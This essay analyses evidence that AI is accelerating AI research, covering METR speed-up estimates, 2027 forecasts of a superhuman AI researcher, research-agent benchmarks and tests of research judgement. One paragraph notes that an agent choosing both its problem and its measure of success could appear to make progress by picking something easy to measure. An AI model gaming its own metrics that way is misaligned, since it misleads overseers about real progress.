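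The November update was a much larger change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result, since 80% of the 0.9 increase on the index is 0.72, and adding that to the baseline of 1 gives 1.72. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

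They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
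| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

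Most of the five methods rely on data from the same company over the same year, so their agreement on similar dates is weaker evidence than it appears. The result is also sensitive to METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the central estimate gives a contribution below 1.45.

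Lifland and colleagues also got a later date from their full model when they assumed that AI's contribution had been 1.2 in May. By the formula used earlier, a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 means researchers went from working twice as fast to nearly six times as fast in half a year. That is possible, but it is a very large change to infer from a few points on a chart and a guess about their cause.

### Agents that carry out research

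Direct tests of AI as a researcher show where the speed-up is likely coming from. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Real training runs would speed up far less than 52 times, because the starting code leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the test still compares models fairly with each other and with people.

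In another project from April 2026, Anthropic's agents worked on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The researchers scored each method on a scale from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two people reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation, and designed every experiment themselves. But the agents worked many more hours than the two people, and their method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

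Agents have since succeeded on a wider set of problems. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents at Anthropic had reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is real research, and good evidence that AI can do more than write the code people ask for. But each failure came with a way to measure it, so the agents could try many methods and keep the one that scored best.

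### Choosing what to study

The results are much less impressive when a model has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers would prefer. To get reliable answers, they had researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. They estimated that a human researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

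Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the rerun is not evidence that judgement is getting worse. But GPT-6.2 Astra was much better than its predecessor at speeding up a small processor, so a model can improve greatly at other work without any visible gain on this test.

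Experienced researchers can be wrong about which project is better, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. Other tests have similar problems. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest, which they did quite badly, but its developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of research quality. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 1,099 real proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends money on the research. They warn that research agents without this ability could produce flawed work on a larger scale.

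Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher was about to go off course, and asked models what to do next. Another model, which could see how each session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is encouraging, but models are still far from matching researchers at their best.

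Poor judgement matters most when experiments are expensive. Across 100 pairs of proposals, a judge who picks the better one 60% of the time makes 10 more good choices than random selection would, and a judge who is right 77% of the time makes 27 more. If each experiment costs a few dollars, the weaker judge can test both proposals and compare the results, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. It can't test both if each experiment is a training run that takes months and a large share of the company's chips.

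An agent that picks both the problem and the measure of success can also appear to make progress by choosing something easy to measure but of little use. People prevented this in all of the successful projects above by setting the goal themselves. Anthropic still sees choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach as human strengths.

Anthropic argues that AI's poor judgement may not slow progress much. Most advances in AI come from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and only a few, such as the transformer, required a new idea. People could therefore set directions while AI does the rest. This is a good argument that AI could speed up research a lot despite poor judgement. It is a weaker argument that the speed-up would keep growing, because people would have to make more decisions as the number of results increased.

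### How much comes from specialised systems

METR's estimate does not separate specialised systems from broad language models, but specialised systems almost certainly account for very little of the speed-up. A tool like AlphaChip affects AI research mainly through better or cheaper chips, and METR concluded that growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. All the evidence of a speed-up in daily work, from merged code to research agents, concerns Claude, which is a broad language model.

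The same is probably true at Google, even though it has used AlphaChip for several generations of processors. Nobody has shown that AlphaChip's layouts made those processors noticeably faster. If the layouts made all of Google's computation 1% cheaper, the benefit would be worthwhile but tiny compared with a doubling in the rate of progress. The measured gains in Google's software came from AlphaEvolve, which uses general language models.

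Reinforcement learning has probably contributed a great deal to recent AI progress, but by training broad models rather than a collection of narrow ones such as AlphaChip. Both AlphaChip and broad reasoning models learn by trial and error from a numerical score. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models, and names heavier use of reinforcement learning as one of several changes that happened at about the same time.

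### What a good chip layout predicts

Success at placement or routing is weak evidence that AI will soon be able to do research in general, because AI could do well at these tasks even if broader ability were far off. A program can score thousands of layouts without waiting for a person, and almost nothing is lost when an attempt fails.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will match human researchers across the board within a few years. The forecaster would expect AI to be good at chip placement by now with a probability of 95% if that is true and 80% if it is not. Learning that AI is good at placement should then raise the 20% only to about 23%. Suppose instead that a model clearly beats experienced researchers at choosing projects, and that the forecaster would have given this a 60% chance in the first case and 15% in the second. This should raise the 20% to 50%.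 The numbers are invented, but the two results would still differ greatly with any numbers that make success at placement likely in both cases.

How a system learned a task also affects what its success implies about its other abilities. CADET learned to route circuit boards from practice boards made for that purpose, so its success is weak evidence of ability at anything except routing. GPT-6 Astra's results on the same boards are better evidence of broad ability because it had no such training, though the boards still came with exact rules for what counts as correct.

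Several observations in 2027 could raise the estimate of how much AI is speeding up research. One would be a second clear acceleration at OpenAI, which reasoning models could not explain because OpenAI already has them. Another would be continued acceleration at Anthropic while its computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. Success with agents' methods on full-sized models would be stronger evidence than more successes on small ones. A good test of agents' judgement would be to have agents and researchers each choose a set of projects, give both sets the same budget and compare the results a few months later.

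The estimate should fall if Anthropic's index returns to rising about 15 points a year, or if it keeps rising quickly while harder-to-score work improves no faster than it used to. It should also fall if the evidence that Anthropic removed shows a large increase in computation for experiments. The forecasts will be tested soon, because the AI Futures Project's full model gives a median date of February 2027 and most of its simpler methods give dates in the second half of that year.
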